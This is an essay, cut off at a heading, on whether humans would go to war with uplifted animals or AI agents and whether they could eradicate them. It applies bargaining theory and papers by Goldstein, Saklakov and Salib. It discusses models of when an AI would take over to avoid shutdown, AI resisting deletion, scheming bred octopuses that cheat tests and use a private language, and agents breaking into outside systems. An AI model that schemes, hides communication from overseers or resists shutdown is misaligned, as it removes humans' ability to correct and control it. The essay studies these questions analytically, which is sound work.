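# Would humans go to war with a newly intelligent population, and could they eradicate it?

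## The question and the populations it is asked about

War between humans and a newly intelligent population has so far existed only in fiction and thought experiments. A newly intelligent population is a non-human group that has recently gained roughly human-level ability to plan, learn and communicate. It could be an animal species bred for intelligence, or a large number of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps by running code, using websites and sending messages. Either population would share places or resources with humans, such as a coastline, a city's sewers, or the computers that much of the economy runs on.

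Discussions of the subject tend to treat three questions as one: whether humans would attack the population, whether it would attack them or fight back, and whether humans could destroy it without doing themselves unacceptable harm. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Humans might attack a population that means them no harm, because they fear what it will be able to do in ten years. A hostile population might avoid fighting because it is weak. Humans might also have good reasons to want a population gone but no way of reaching it.

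In the study of war, a preventive war is one that a side starts now because it expects the other to grow stronger, while a pre-emptive attack is one it launches because it expects to be attacked soon. Preventive war is the more troubling possibility for a newly intelligent population, because the population's growth alone could prompt it, without any hostile act or plan. A reprisal is harm done in response to an attack, to punish it or to deter another.

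### Eradication and suppression

People who deal with invasive species have more precise terms than "destroy" for what humans might try to do. The European Union's law on invasive species, *Regulation (EU) No 1143/2014* (2014), defines eradication as the "complete and permanent removal of a population", whether the animals are killed or taken away in cages. "Population control", or more plainly suppression, means keeping numbers as low as possible where eradication is impossible. Containment means putting up barriers to stop the population from spreading beyond the area it already holds.

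An eradication campaign can stop once the population is gone, while suppression needs continued funding. Suppression is often good enough for ordinary pests, but it looks much worse against a population that learns. Killing 99% of a population of 5 million would leave 50,000 survivors who know what humans tried and have a motive for reprisal.

Population growth makes eradication harder. If a population would double in a year when left alone, humans have to remove more than half of it every year before it shrinks. A high removal rate, the share of a population that humans kill or take away in a given period, usually also means more non-target deaths, which are deaths of animals the campaign did not aim at.

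It is less obvious what counts as a "member" of a population of AI agents. Stopping every running agent would not eradicate the population if a copy of the underlying model survived on a disk, because anyone with suitable hardware, including another agent, could start it again. The strict definition therefore has to cover stored copies as well as running ones.

The European law would fit an uplifted animal badly. It excludes genetically modified organisms, and it treats a species as alien only outside its natural range, so intelligent octopuses living in their home waters would not count as alien. It does require anyone who gets a permit to do research on a listed invasive species to file a contingency plan for escapes that includes an eradication plan, but that requirement was not written with intelligent animals in mind.

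### Where the scenarios come from

The fullest account of such a war is still a satirical novel, Karel Čapek's *The War with the Newts* (published in Czech in 1936; David Wyllie's English translation put online in 2006). Humans find a species of child-sized newt near Sumatra and put it to work under water. The seafaring states then arm their newts to defend their own shores. By the time people start to worry, there are about 20 billion newts, by one character's count ten times the number of people. The newts cannot work with fire, so they depend on humans for metal and explosives. Nobody knows what they do with these materials on the seabed, because the divers who investigate keep drowning.

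The newts need shallow water to live in and there are too many of them, so they begin to blow up the edges of the continents. They have no particular hatred of people. The first large explosion kills 346 people on the Louisiana coast, and the newts' leader sends a telegram of condolence. When Britain cuts off their supplies, the newts sink its ships and blockade its ports. British commanders pour bacteria, petroleum and acid into the Thames, and the newts respond with poison gas over a hundred miles of coast. The newts offer to buy land for gold, but the British government refuses, saying it will not negotiate with animals.

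At a conference, the other states refuse to recognise the newts as a power, since each would then have to treat its own newts as members of a foreign state. This leaves them with no one to declare war on. They also keep selling the newts explosives, because every government suspects that its rivals will. Humans never come close to eradicating the newts. In the last chapter Čapek, arguing with himself about how to end the book, can find only one way to get rid of them: they split into two nations and go to war, and the better-armed side releases poisons and bacteria that spread through all the oceans and kill every newt.

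Čapek's novel lays out a chain of steps (economic dependence, secrecy, an embargo, reprisal, and rivalry among the human states). Most of these steps have real counterparts that readers can check, though the novel itself is not evidence that events would go this way.

David Brin, the science-fiction writer who popularised the word "uplift", imagined a friendlier outcome. Uplift means raising an animal species to human-like intelligence by breeding or genetic change. In an interview for Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?* series, Brin described a future that humans share with "neo-dolphins and neo-chimpanzees" who speak, invent and vote. But he expected the early experiments to cause a lot of pain and give poor results, and he thought only a "total surveillance world state" could prevent anyone from trying. If he is right, the first uplifted animals might well come from a careless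 project that no government had approved.

*The Moral Duty of Uplift (in David Brin's Sense)*, a blog essay in favour of uplift, addresses the risk of war by proposing to domesticate animals while making them smarter, so that they are nonviolent at least toward humans, much as people turned wolves into dogs. Its candidates are bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas, dolphins and octopuses. Julian Keenan, a biologist at Montclair State University, told Gizmodo that most cognitive neuroscientists would name chimpanzees and bonobos first, chiefly because of evidence that chimpanzees are self-aware. But apes would be about the weakest opponents in a war among the essay's candidates, because they are few, breed slowly and are easy to spot.

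Octopuses entered the discussion partly as a joke. *Save Humanity! Breed Sapient Octopuses!*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, proposed breeding them as a safe stand-in for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across the board). The post assumes that octopuses have a tenth of human intelligence and that each generation improves by 5%. After 50 generations, their intelligence would have multiplied by about 11.5 (1.05 to the power of 50), enough to pass human level. The larger Pacific striped octopus matures at six months, so 50 generations would take about 25 years.

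The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are guesses, and it isn't clear that "a tenth of human intelligence" is a quantity that can be multiplied. Commenters on the post raised a better objection, which is that breeders can only select among the gene variants a species already has, and must wait for new mutations once those run out. Others pointed to guppies, whose brains grew 9% in two generations of selection, and to the large changes breeders produced in wolves. One reply was that dogs took about 2,000 generations. Octopuses, especially their larvae, are also hard to raise in captivity.

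A reply in the comments argued that the danger of war was small, because humans know how to stop breeding octopuses once they reach human intelligence. Even then, it said, the octopuses might take a long time to learn the technology required to win a war, and each lives only about two years, which leaves little time to learn anything. The argument about time seems strong for octopuses on their own, since a human engineer spends ten times an octopus's whole life in education. It is much weaker if humans teach them, or if humans give them weapons, as in Čapek's book.

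Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, devised a harsher version after a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher in the field. In his scenario, a company uses a magically fast process to breed octopuses until they match the best research scientists, selecting throughout for kindness, loyalty and obedience. Some early generations lie under pressure or cheat on tests, but later ones pass every behavioural check. The company ends up with 5 million octopuses, linked by internal chat channels, that speak both English and a private language, "octopese", which no human understands.

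Greenblatt then asked how likely it was that these octopuses were scheming, or secretly working against their keepers, and would seize power if they could. He said around 65%, and Kokotajlo said roughly 90%. One objection was that people domesticated foxes in very few generations, so niceness may be easier to breed than genius. Another was that humans could learn octopese by having some octopuses translate and checking them against others, since one honest translator would be enough to reveal the secret. Greenblatt later gave more weight to the smart octopuses having shown no signs of scheming, and lowered his estimate to about 50%, or about 20% if they had no private language.

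These are personal guesses about an imaginary animal, and Greenblatt thinks looking at AI directly is more informative. The 65% is the probability that the population would seize power *if it could*, not the probability of a war, since it may never get the chance. Still, the guesses bear on the plan to domesticate uplifted animals, because the company in the scenario did that and two people who had thought hard about it still considered betrayal more likely than not, at least at first. One commenter suggested that humans could also lose control without any scheming or violence, if organisations that let octopuses make their decisions outcompete those that don't.

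AI agents are the only candidate population that anyone is now building at scale. Companies copy them, sell them and give them access to other people's computers. During tests in 2026, agents broke into the systems of outside organisations. The philosopher Simon Goldstein has asked whether humans and AI systems would go to war.

### Six properties that decide the answers

Arguments about each population draw on much the same facts: its numbers, rate of increase, dependence on humans, concealment, organisation and ability to communicate. The table compares octopuses, rats and AI agents on these points. It includes rats because humans have fought them for centuries and because they live closer to people than any of the usual candidates for uplift. The animal columns describe the animals as they are now, except where the table mentions breeding or a scenario.

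| Property | Octopuses | Rats | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | No good count in the wild; 5 million in Greenblatt's scenario | Very large, in and around most human settlements | As many as the available computers can run |
| Rate of increase | Fast; one species matures at about six months | Faster; they mature in two to three months and have several litters a year | A new copy in minutes or hours, until the hardware runs out |
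| Dependence on humans | None in the wild; a bred colony would need people for tanks, metal and machines | They eat human food and waste, but can live without it | Near total: electricity, chips, networks and repairs |
| Concealment | Camouflage, tiny hiding places, almost every part of the sea | Burrows, walls and sewers, mostly at night | A stored copy is just a file; running many copies uses power that operators can measure |
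| Organisation | Mostly solitary | Colonies, with no coordination between them | They can divide up work and exchange messages in large groups |
| Ability to communicate | Skin colour and posture; no known language | Scent and calls, many too high for human ears | Human languages, plus codes that people may not be able to read |

Some of the octopus entries come from an April Fools' piece about the coming octopus civilisation in Palladium, a political magazine, but the quotations from biologists in it are real. Piero Amodio of Cambridge said that octopuses live in "almost all marine habitats", from the tropics to the poles, and tend to be solitary. Graziano Fiorito, of the marine research station in Naples, said that aggression towards humans is "very rare" and happens in self-defence. The largest "city" in the piece is a patch of seabed off Australia where researchers saw fifteen octopuses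 living together. So an octopus population would start out well hidden and badly organised. Breeding for intelligence alone might not change that, and octopuses that avoid each other would struggle to fight as an army, however intelligent they were.

AI agents come close to the reverse. They are good at organising and communicating, but they depend on humans for almost everything. People could cut the agents' power, but the same power runs hospitals and banks. When two populations depend on each other, an attack also harms the side that starts it. In Čapek's novel, the business press objects to an embargo on the newts for a similar reason, because farmers and factories had come to live off the trade.

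Communication also has both benefits and risks. A treaty is impossible without it, and one of Čapek's characters finds the newts' silence more frightening than any demand would be. But a population that can talk to humans can also talk among its own members, perhaps in a way that humans cannot follow. Removing the private language lowered Greenblatt's estimate by 15 percentage points at first, and by 30 after he revised it.

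### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has fought such a war, so everything we can say about it comes from cases that partly resemble it. Theories of war explain why two sides may fight when a deal would have left both better off. Experiments and surveys measure how people react to rivals and to minds unlike their own, and historical records show what human groups did when they met on the same land. Field studies follow animals that learned to raid crops or attack people. Evidence on whether humans could eradicate such a population comes from eradication campaigns, which have clear outcomes and often good records, and from wars against insurgents who hid among civilians. Tests and incidents with AI agents are the newest source, and studies of ecological and social damage show how drastic measures harm the people who take them.

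Each of these is biased in a partly predictable direction. The targets of eradication campaigns never understood that a campaign was under way, so the success rates probably overstate the chance of eradicating a population that does understand. Insurgents did understand, but the armies that fought them mostly wanted obedience and had moral and political reasons not to kill everyone. Those reasons might be weaker against non-humans, in which case the record of insurgents who survived would overstate how safe a hidden population would be.

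## Why two sides may fight although both lose by it

Wars destroy things that the winner would have liked to keep. Two sides that can foresee roughly how a war would end could agree on that outcome beforehand and avoid the deaths and damage. For the political scientist James Fearon, the central puzzle about war was why they fight anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he argued that most explanations give reasons why a side might want to fight without showing why the two sides could not find a deal they both preferred. An explanation of war between humans and a newly intelligent population would also have to show why they could not find such a deal, even if both wanted the same coast or the same computers.

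### The range of deals both sides prefer

The standard answer starts by modeling war as a lottery. Two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and otherwise B wins. Fighting destroys a share d of the prize whoever wins, and the winner takes what is left. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell gives A's expected gain from war as p(1 − d) and B's as (1 − p)(1 − d).

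A should therefore accept any peaceful share of at least p(1 − d). B should accept any split that leaves it at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so A's share can go as high as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides prefer any split between these limits to war. This bargaining range has a width of d. If the odds are even and war would destroy 20% of the prize, each side expects 0.4 of the prize from fighting, and both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

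Fearon gives the example of two people who can either divide $100 between them or each pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. The gamble is worth $30 to each, so both are better off with any split that gives each person more than $30.

The result needs three assumptions. There has to be one true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it. Neither side can like risk so much that it would prefer an even chance of getting everything or nothing to getting half for certain. And the two sides must be able to divide the prize, which looks like the weakest assumption here. Two groups can split a bay, but it's hard to see how they could split the question of whether one of them may go on existing. Fearon thinks truly indivisible disputes are rare, because sides can pay each other or bring other issues into the deal. In 1898, for example, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba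 from Spain to avoid a war over it.

Powell argues that even if the prize can't be divided, the two sides could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, and save what the war would have destroyed. The problem is whether each side can trust the other to accept a loss. A population that had lost a draw over its own existence would have nothing to lose by fighting anyway, and humans would know this before the draw.

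### When the sides disagree about who would win

Suppose the two sides estimate their chances differently. Each demands a share at least equal to its own estimated chance of victory multiplied by (1 − d), where d is the fraction of what they are fighting over that war would destroy. If the two estimates add up to more than 1/(1 − d), no split can satisfy both sides. If war would destroy 20%, this threshold is 1.25.

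Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and humans put their chance of winning at 95% while the population puts its own at 40%. Humans would then demand at least 0.76 of the prize and the population at least 0.32. These demands add up to 1.08, more than the whole prize, so no deal would satisfy both sides. A smaller disagreement can leave room for a deal. If humans put their chance at 80%, the demands would add up to 0.96, and both sides would accept a narrow range of deals.

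The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides can disagree about their chances of winning and still be able to reach a deal. At 40% destruction the limit rises to about 1.67, and the first pair of estimates no longer rules out a deal. If war would destroy half the prize, the limit is 2, and even two sides that are each certain of victory should settle. This assumes that they agree about how much war would destroy, but a side that is sure of winning may well also expect a short war that destroys little.

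It is harder to explain why sensible opponents would disagree about their odds of winning. Fearon borrows an argument from the economist John Harsanyi that two fully rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same odds. If they don't, either someone is reasoning badly or one side knows something that the other doesn't. A side with hidden strengths often has good reasons not to reveal them. Weak sides would claim the same strengths, so its opponent wouldn't believe a mere claim, and proving it could give the advantage away. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan could not convince Russia that its forces were good just by saying so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

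This problem would be acute for a newly intelligent population. To prove they could sabotage a harbour, octopuses would have to show humans how, and the harbour's owners would then guard against it. AI agents that demonstrated a way into a power company's computers would lose it as soon as engineers repaired the flaw. Hiding such abilities protects a weak population, but it also prevents humans from learning how much a war would harm them.

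A weak side may even choose a war it expects to lose. Fearon gives the examples of the Finns and the Chechens, who may have fought the Soviet Union and Russia respectively to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. A newly intelligent population that expected to deal with many human governments, one after another, could have the same motive.

Hidden information explains the start of a war better than its length. Powell cites figures showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually know a good deal about each other's strength and resolve, so something else must be keeping them from a settlement.

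### Attacking because the other side is growing

A commitment problem may prevent a deal that both sides want, because one side cannot guarantee that it will keep the deal later. Preventive war is the clearest example.

Suppose humans and the new population compete over two rounds of equal length, perhaps two decades, with a prize worth 1 in each. A war in the first round settles both rounds and destroys 20% of each prize. Humans would win a war now with probability 0.9, but only 0.2 once the population has grown. War now is therefore worth an expected 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to humans.

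To avoid war, the population can give up everything in the first round, which is worth 1 to humans. By the second round it could get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by fighting, so it will not accept less, and humans can get at most 0.36. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.36 to humans, which is less than they expect from war, so they attack.

This war leaves humans with 1.44 and the population with 0.16, a total of 1.60 out of a possible 2. Both would do better if humans got the whole first round and 60% of the second, which would give humans 1.60 and the population 0.40. The population could promise this, but by the second round it could take 0.64 by force, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.40. Humans can foresee this, so they have no reason to trust the promise.

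The table varies two of the numbers. Humans start with a 0.9 chance of winning in every row, and the peace values assume that the population gives up the whole first round.

| Share destroyed | Humans' later chance of winning | War now is worth | Peace is worth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.44 | 1.16 to 1.36 | Humans attack |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.44 | 1.32 to 1.52 | Depends on who sets the terms in round two |
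| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.44 | 1.48 to 1.68 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.52 | Peace |

In the second row, the party that can make a final offer in round two keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If humans expect to be that party, they can wait. The last row has the same steep decline as the first, but the losses from war are larger, so it isn't worth starting.

The two-round example may make peace look easier than it is, because the first round is half of everything at stake. In Powell's version, the rounds never end and both sides are very patient, so a single round is almost none of what is at stake. The declining side then attacks whenever the one-round fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d. If war destroys 20% (d = 0.2), a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. In the two-round example, war became certain only when humans' chances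 fell by more than 60 points.

The speed of a shift in power therefore matters as much as its size. Selectively breeding octopuses would change each side's odds of winning a war only gradually. Peace would be harder to keep with AI agents that became much more capable from one year to the next.

Neither side in this case misunderstands the situation. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once the other side is strong, not because it expects the other to attack later. On his reading of the 1991 war over Kuwait, Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given it great bargaining power. Humans could likewise be quite sure that an octopus nation would never attack them and still go to war to avoid having to ask its permission to fish.

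The value of 1.44 for preventive war assumes that one human victory decides both rounds. If the population survived the war, recovered, and faced humans in round two with the same strength as before, war would bring humans 0.72 in the first round and at most 0.36 in the second. That total of at most 1.08 is less than the 1.36 that peace could bring them. So the case for attacking early depends on whether humans could not just defeat the population in battle but eradicate it, or at least keep it weak permanently.

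Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the ground would have been stronger in the next dispute. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell reworks, such concessions need not lead to war, even though each invites another. If each one changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the stronger side can make a long series of small demands, and the other gives way every time without a fight. War comes when a single concession changes the odds sharply. In one of Powell's versions, where fighting remains damaging however patient the sides are, war requires a jump of at least d/(1 − d), which is again 25 points at 20% destruction. Selling Čapek's newts a little more metal every year might have avoided war in this way, but selling them explosives changed the odds sharply.

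### Striking first, and the cost of standing guard

A side may strike pre-emptively to gain the advantage of surprise, even if neither side is growing. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a fair fight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to keep the peace.

An advantage to striking first shrinks the range of peace deals that both sides will keep. Suppose each side has a 0.65 chance of winning if it strikes first and a 0.35 chance if it strikes second, and the winner takes everything that survives the war. If war destroys 20% of what is at stake, each side expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the original total from a surprise attack, so no division of the total can give both sides as much as they expect from attacking. At that level of destruction, no deal between evenly matched sides will hold once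 striking first raises the chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points over striking second.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first often starts wars on its own. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about that advantage, they didn't think one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that the fear of surprise narrows the range of settlements both sides would prefer to war, making other problems harder to solve. The newly intelligent case could be worse than 1914, because surprise might almost entirely decide the outcome. Humans would do best against a population that had not yet scattered or hidden, and AI agents would do best if they spread copies of themselves before anyone noticed.

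War can also come more slowly, without growth or surprise, because it can be expensive for each side to stay armed against the other forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship, although he apparently believed that deterrence would work. In Powell's model of the problem, if both sides are very patient, at least one prefers war when it would destroy a smaller share of the resources than the two sides together spend on keeping the peace. If humans spent 15% of the disputed resources on watching the population, and the population spent 10% on defending itself, the total would be 25%, and at least one side would prefer a war that destroyed 20%.

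Suppression has the same flaw. Paying for patrols, sensors and inspections every year would give people a reason to attempt eradication, at least if they believed it could succeed.

### Goldstein's argument about AI

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies this theory to AI systems. He considers systems that have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason about what humans will do, and have roughly human-level power. He argues that information failures and commitment problems are both especially likely between humans and such systems.

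His case for information failure rests partly on the difficulty of measuring an AI system's strength in war. Developers test AI systems with sets of questions and tasks, and there is no obvious way to convert test scores into a chance of winning a war. Developers also have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals, because its methods emerge from training rather than a written design. Systems can also behave in surprising ways in situations unlike their tests. A war between humans and AI would have no precedent, and each side would have unusual strengths and weaknesses, such as a computer's immunity to biological weapons.

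This shows that the outcome would be hard to predict, but not that the two sides would disagree about it, since they might be equally unsure. Goldstein recognises this gap and gives three reasons for disagreement: AI systems may analyse evidence differently, humans may be overconfident, and both sides have reasons to bluff. The first reason seems weaker for AI systems trained on human writing than it would be for octopuses. Overconfidence looks more serious. Goldstein expects that many people will assume AI systems will always be docile, and so put the human chance of victory at 100%. If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, that belief rules out any deal once the AI side puts its own chance of victory above 25%.

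His formulas contain two slips that don't affect his verbal argument. He gives the upper end of the bargaining range as (1 − p)(1 − d), which at even odds would shrink the range to a single point. His condition for no deal would also rule out a deal between sides that agree completely about the odds.

The argument for a commitment problem rests on the growth of AI capabilities. Researchers have found that language models improve in a regular way as developers add data and computing power. Models have also gained some abilities suddenly, and AI systems that help to build better AI systems could speed up this progress. Goldstein concludes that humans would have good reason to expect a large, rapid and uneven loss of power, the kind that makes preventive war worthwhile.

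The two halves of this argument are in some tension. The regular improvement is in models' ability to predict text, and if test scores don't translate into odds of victory, neither does that ability. But preventive war depends on what the declining side expects. People who watched AI systems improve every few months might fear the worst without a reliable estimate of their odds, so poor measurement could make the problem worse.

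Goldstein thinks some of the most natural bargains would be unstable because they would shift power. Accepting an off-switch would make AI systems weaker, and being allowed to improve themselves would make them stronger. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift power somewhat. Fearon's result about small concessions suggests this is too pessimistic. A limit on computing power that rose slightly each year might never give either side a reason to fight. An off-switch is harder to concede in small steps, so it is more dangerous to bargain over.

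The article also discusses the lack of focal points, which are recognised limits that can keep a war from becoming total. It proposes remedies including trade and legal rights for AI systems.

### Saklakov's game of trust and pre-emption

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the conflict from the AI's side. The AI earns a reward of 1 in every period it runs, but in any period humans may shut it down permanently. It can take over, which carries a one-time penalty, and after that nobody can shut it down.

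Whether an AI should take over depends on how much it values the future. Suppose each period counts for 99% as much as the one before, and the risk of shutdown is 1% per period. Staying obedient is then worth about 50 periods of reward, while taking over is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses in the takeover. The AI should take over if it would lose less than about 49 periods of reward. If each period counts for only 90% as much as the one before and the shutdown risk is 10%, that limit falls to 3.7. A very short-sighted AI, for which each period counts half as much as the one before, should not take over even if it would lose nothing in the takeover and the shutdown risk is 50%.

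Saklakov then adds a human authority that can either trust the AI or pre-empt it by trying to shut it down. He describes most of the payoffs in words:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trust** | High for both | Very low for humans; the AI gets the value of a takeover |
| **Humans pre-empt** | Moderate for humans; zero for the AI | Low for both |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. If the AI would lose by taking over, trust and cooperation form an equilibrium. If it would gain or break even, they don't, because humans foresee a betrayal and move to shut the AI down, and the AI fights. Saklakov concludes that lasting peace is possible only when fighting would leave the AI worse off. Even that may not be enough, because humans who wrongly suspect the AI still have a reason to strike.

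His conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead ended in shutdown, the patient AI in the first example would need a better than 51% chance of success before it was worth trying, even if the attempt had no other downside. A weak population would therefore usually not attempt a takeover, however resentful it was.

The risk that humans will shut the AI down also matters, because it is much of the AI's reason to fight in this model. If that risk falls from 1% to 0.1% per period, obedience is worth about 91 instead of 50, and the largest loss the AI should accept to take over falls from 49 to 8. With no risk of shutdown, the AI should never attempt a takeover.

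That points to a deal in which the AI accepts limits and humans make shutdown rarer. Saklakov's game doesn't allow such a deal, because the players cannot make offers or divide anything. In the bargaining model, a side that would gain by fighting is dissatisfied, but the other side can often prevent a war by offering it more. His game is best read as describing what happens when bargaining has failed or nobody has tried it. In real life, humans might also struggle to make such an offer believable. As long as they could still shut the AI down, their promise not to would be as doubtful as the growing population's promise in the two-round example.

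### Where the model fits badly

Both models treat each side as a single actor, which a new population might not be. Goldstein responds that AI systems could form something like a government, through strikes, shared funds and mutual protection, and that even without one they could fight a guerrilla or civil war inside human states. This is a fair reply about war, but it doesn't show how the two sides could make peace. A scattered population can do damage without having anyone who can sign a treaty and make the rest obey it. If there were 1,000 independent groups and each had a 99.9% chance of keeping a truce for a year, the chance that all of them kept it would be only about 37%. After a breach, humans would have to decide whether it was a crime or an act of war. A treaty with octopuses would be even harder to make and keep, because they are solitary.

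Humans are divided too, and rivalry between their governments, like that in Čapek's novel, could keep them from starting a preventive war, because no state wants to weaken itself alone. The same rivalry could also keep them from jointly limiting the new population's growth. Saklakov discusses rival human groups and multiple AI systems but leaves the formal analysis for later work. He conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from a takeover could draw all the others into a conflict.

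Goldstein says that strategic models don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side's losses from fighting shrink towards nothing. The algebra still works when power is this unequal, but the weaker side gets very little. If humans would win with probability 0.99 and lose only 1% of the prize by fighting, the population can expect a share of between 1% and 2%. Learning the population's language and drafting a treaty could easily use up more than the 1% that peace would save humans, so they might never open negotiations.

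But destroying even a weak population could do humans a lot of damage. Suppose humans again have a 99% chance of winning, but winning would destroy 20% of what they were fighting for, because the population lives in their sewers or runs on their power grid. The population could then hold out for up to about 21% of the prize. A population that could never win gets almost all its bargaining power from the damage humans would do to themselves by destroying it.

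Leaders may not care about the same losses as everyone else. Fearon thinks it is very important in practice that leaders can enjoy a war's benefits while others suffer, but he leaves this out of his analysis. Goldstein also leaves out leaders and interest groups, arguing that nobody can predict the motives of future politicians. Powell's model includes rulers, who may fight because victory would help them stay in office.

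This motive can be so strong that nothing the population offers would make the rulers prefer peace. In one hypothetical case, a government controls 80% of what the state has and must leave 20% to the opposition. Its chance of staying in power is 50% in peace and 90% after winning a war. The state has a 90% chance of winning, and war would destroy 20% of the prize. For the rulers, war is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.53 of the prize. Even if the population surrendered the entire prize, peace would be worth only 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.50, to the rulers. The example assumes that voters or generals would reward a victory this generously, but a war that shut down hospitals might instead reduce the government's chance of staying in power.

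Goldstein adds that AI systems could make tempting scapegoats, because they aren't human and people could easily blame them for lost jobs. He also expects fear to grow as AI systems gain power, as it has between ethnic groups that had lived together peacefully until one felt its position weakening. And AI systems may act so fast that humans have to decide in a hurry, which makes mistakes more likely.

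Fear doesn't always make war more likely, though. People who fear a population may overestimate its strength, which makes them more willing to settle, or overestimate how fast it will grow, which makes them more willing to attack. The model explains why the two mistakes have opposite effects, but it can't predict which one people would make.

Fearon's theory also can't predict when a particular war would break out. Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one dispute turned violent and another didn't is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Even if humans and a newly intelligent population met every condition for a preventive war, they might not fight one.

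## Arrangements that could keep the peace

If two sides fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal, anything that makes the deal worth keeping could prevent the war. In the most detailed proposal of this kind, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies can. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems can feel anything.

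### Trade and legal rights

Under current law an AI system is the property of its developer. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals has good reason to delete it if a replacement would share 80%. The system has equally good reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals once it is deleted. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side. A shutdown that benefits the company therefore puts everyone else at risk of retaliation too.

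Salib and Goldstein model this as a game that the two sides play once. Each side can attack, which means permanently disabling the other, or leave it alone.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. The numbers are invented, but the result depends only on their order, which assumes that attacking is better than defending. The two authors accept that other games might fit, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

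Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to delete them. A right not to be deleted helps only in some cases. In one version humans exploit the AIs but treat them well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to them and rebelling only 1,000, while humans get 3,500. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this solution would disappear, because humans would want more than 3,000 and the AIs more than 1,000, with only 3,999 to share. Treating the AIs well also leaves less for humans, so the AIs would expect humans to stop.

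Trade is different because each deal leaves both sides better off. In the model, every completed exchange is worth 3 to each side, and courts make cheating unprofitable. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Each side is deterred from attacking because a war would end the trade. Neither has to sign a promise not to fight, which no court could enforce because the winner of the war would control the courts or have destroyed them.

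This count ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general just mean more exchanges, but if a side is even slightly too impatient, no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange counts for 99.9% as much as the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking pays better. Trade pays better only if the figure is above 99.94%. With one exchange a day, that means a side must discount the future by less than about 20% per year. With one exchange a year, the limit is 0.06%. So trade has to be frequent, or large compared with what a side could seize in a war.

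Trade also takes some trust to begin. Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, a side that expects to be attacked should attack, because a trader who is attacked gets nothing. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by attacking when it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to trade. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein think granting legal rights could help even if it didn't change what either side gains, because it would show that humans intend to trade.

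The evidence that trade prevents violence comes from humans, and it may not apply to a population that can copy itself. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict.

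One objection is that rights would speed up the shift in power, because an AI with money can buy computing power, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the war. That is true in their game, where war is certain without rights, but in the bargaining model war often isn't certain. They concede that a delay could make the war much worse if the AI used the time to become so strong that it neither feared nor needed humans.

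The two-round example of preventive war gives a rough idea of how much trade would have to add to keep the peace. Humans expected 1.44 from war and at most 1.36 from peace. If trade added more than 4% to the prize in each peaceful round, and humans kept the gain, peace would be the better choice for them. But if the AIs' earnings also cut humans' later chance of winning from 20% to 10%, trade would have to add more than 8%.

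To slow the shift, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not invest in weapons, or improve their own abilities without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped an AI gain uncontrollable power, since it might cause no immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein would also refuse AIs broad privacy rights, which would make their strength harder to judge. They would refuse them the right to reproduce as well, because AIs can copy themselves so quickly. All this assumes that voters would accept AI rights.

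### Whether the strong trade with the weak

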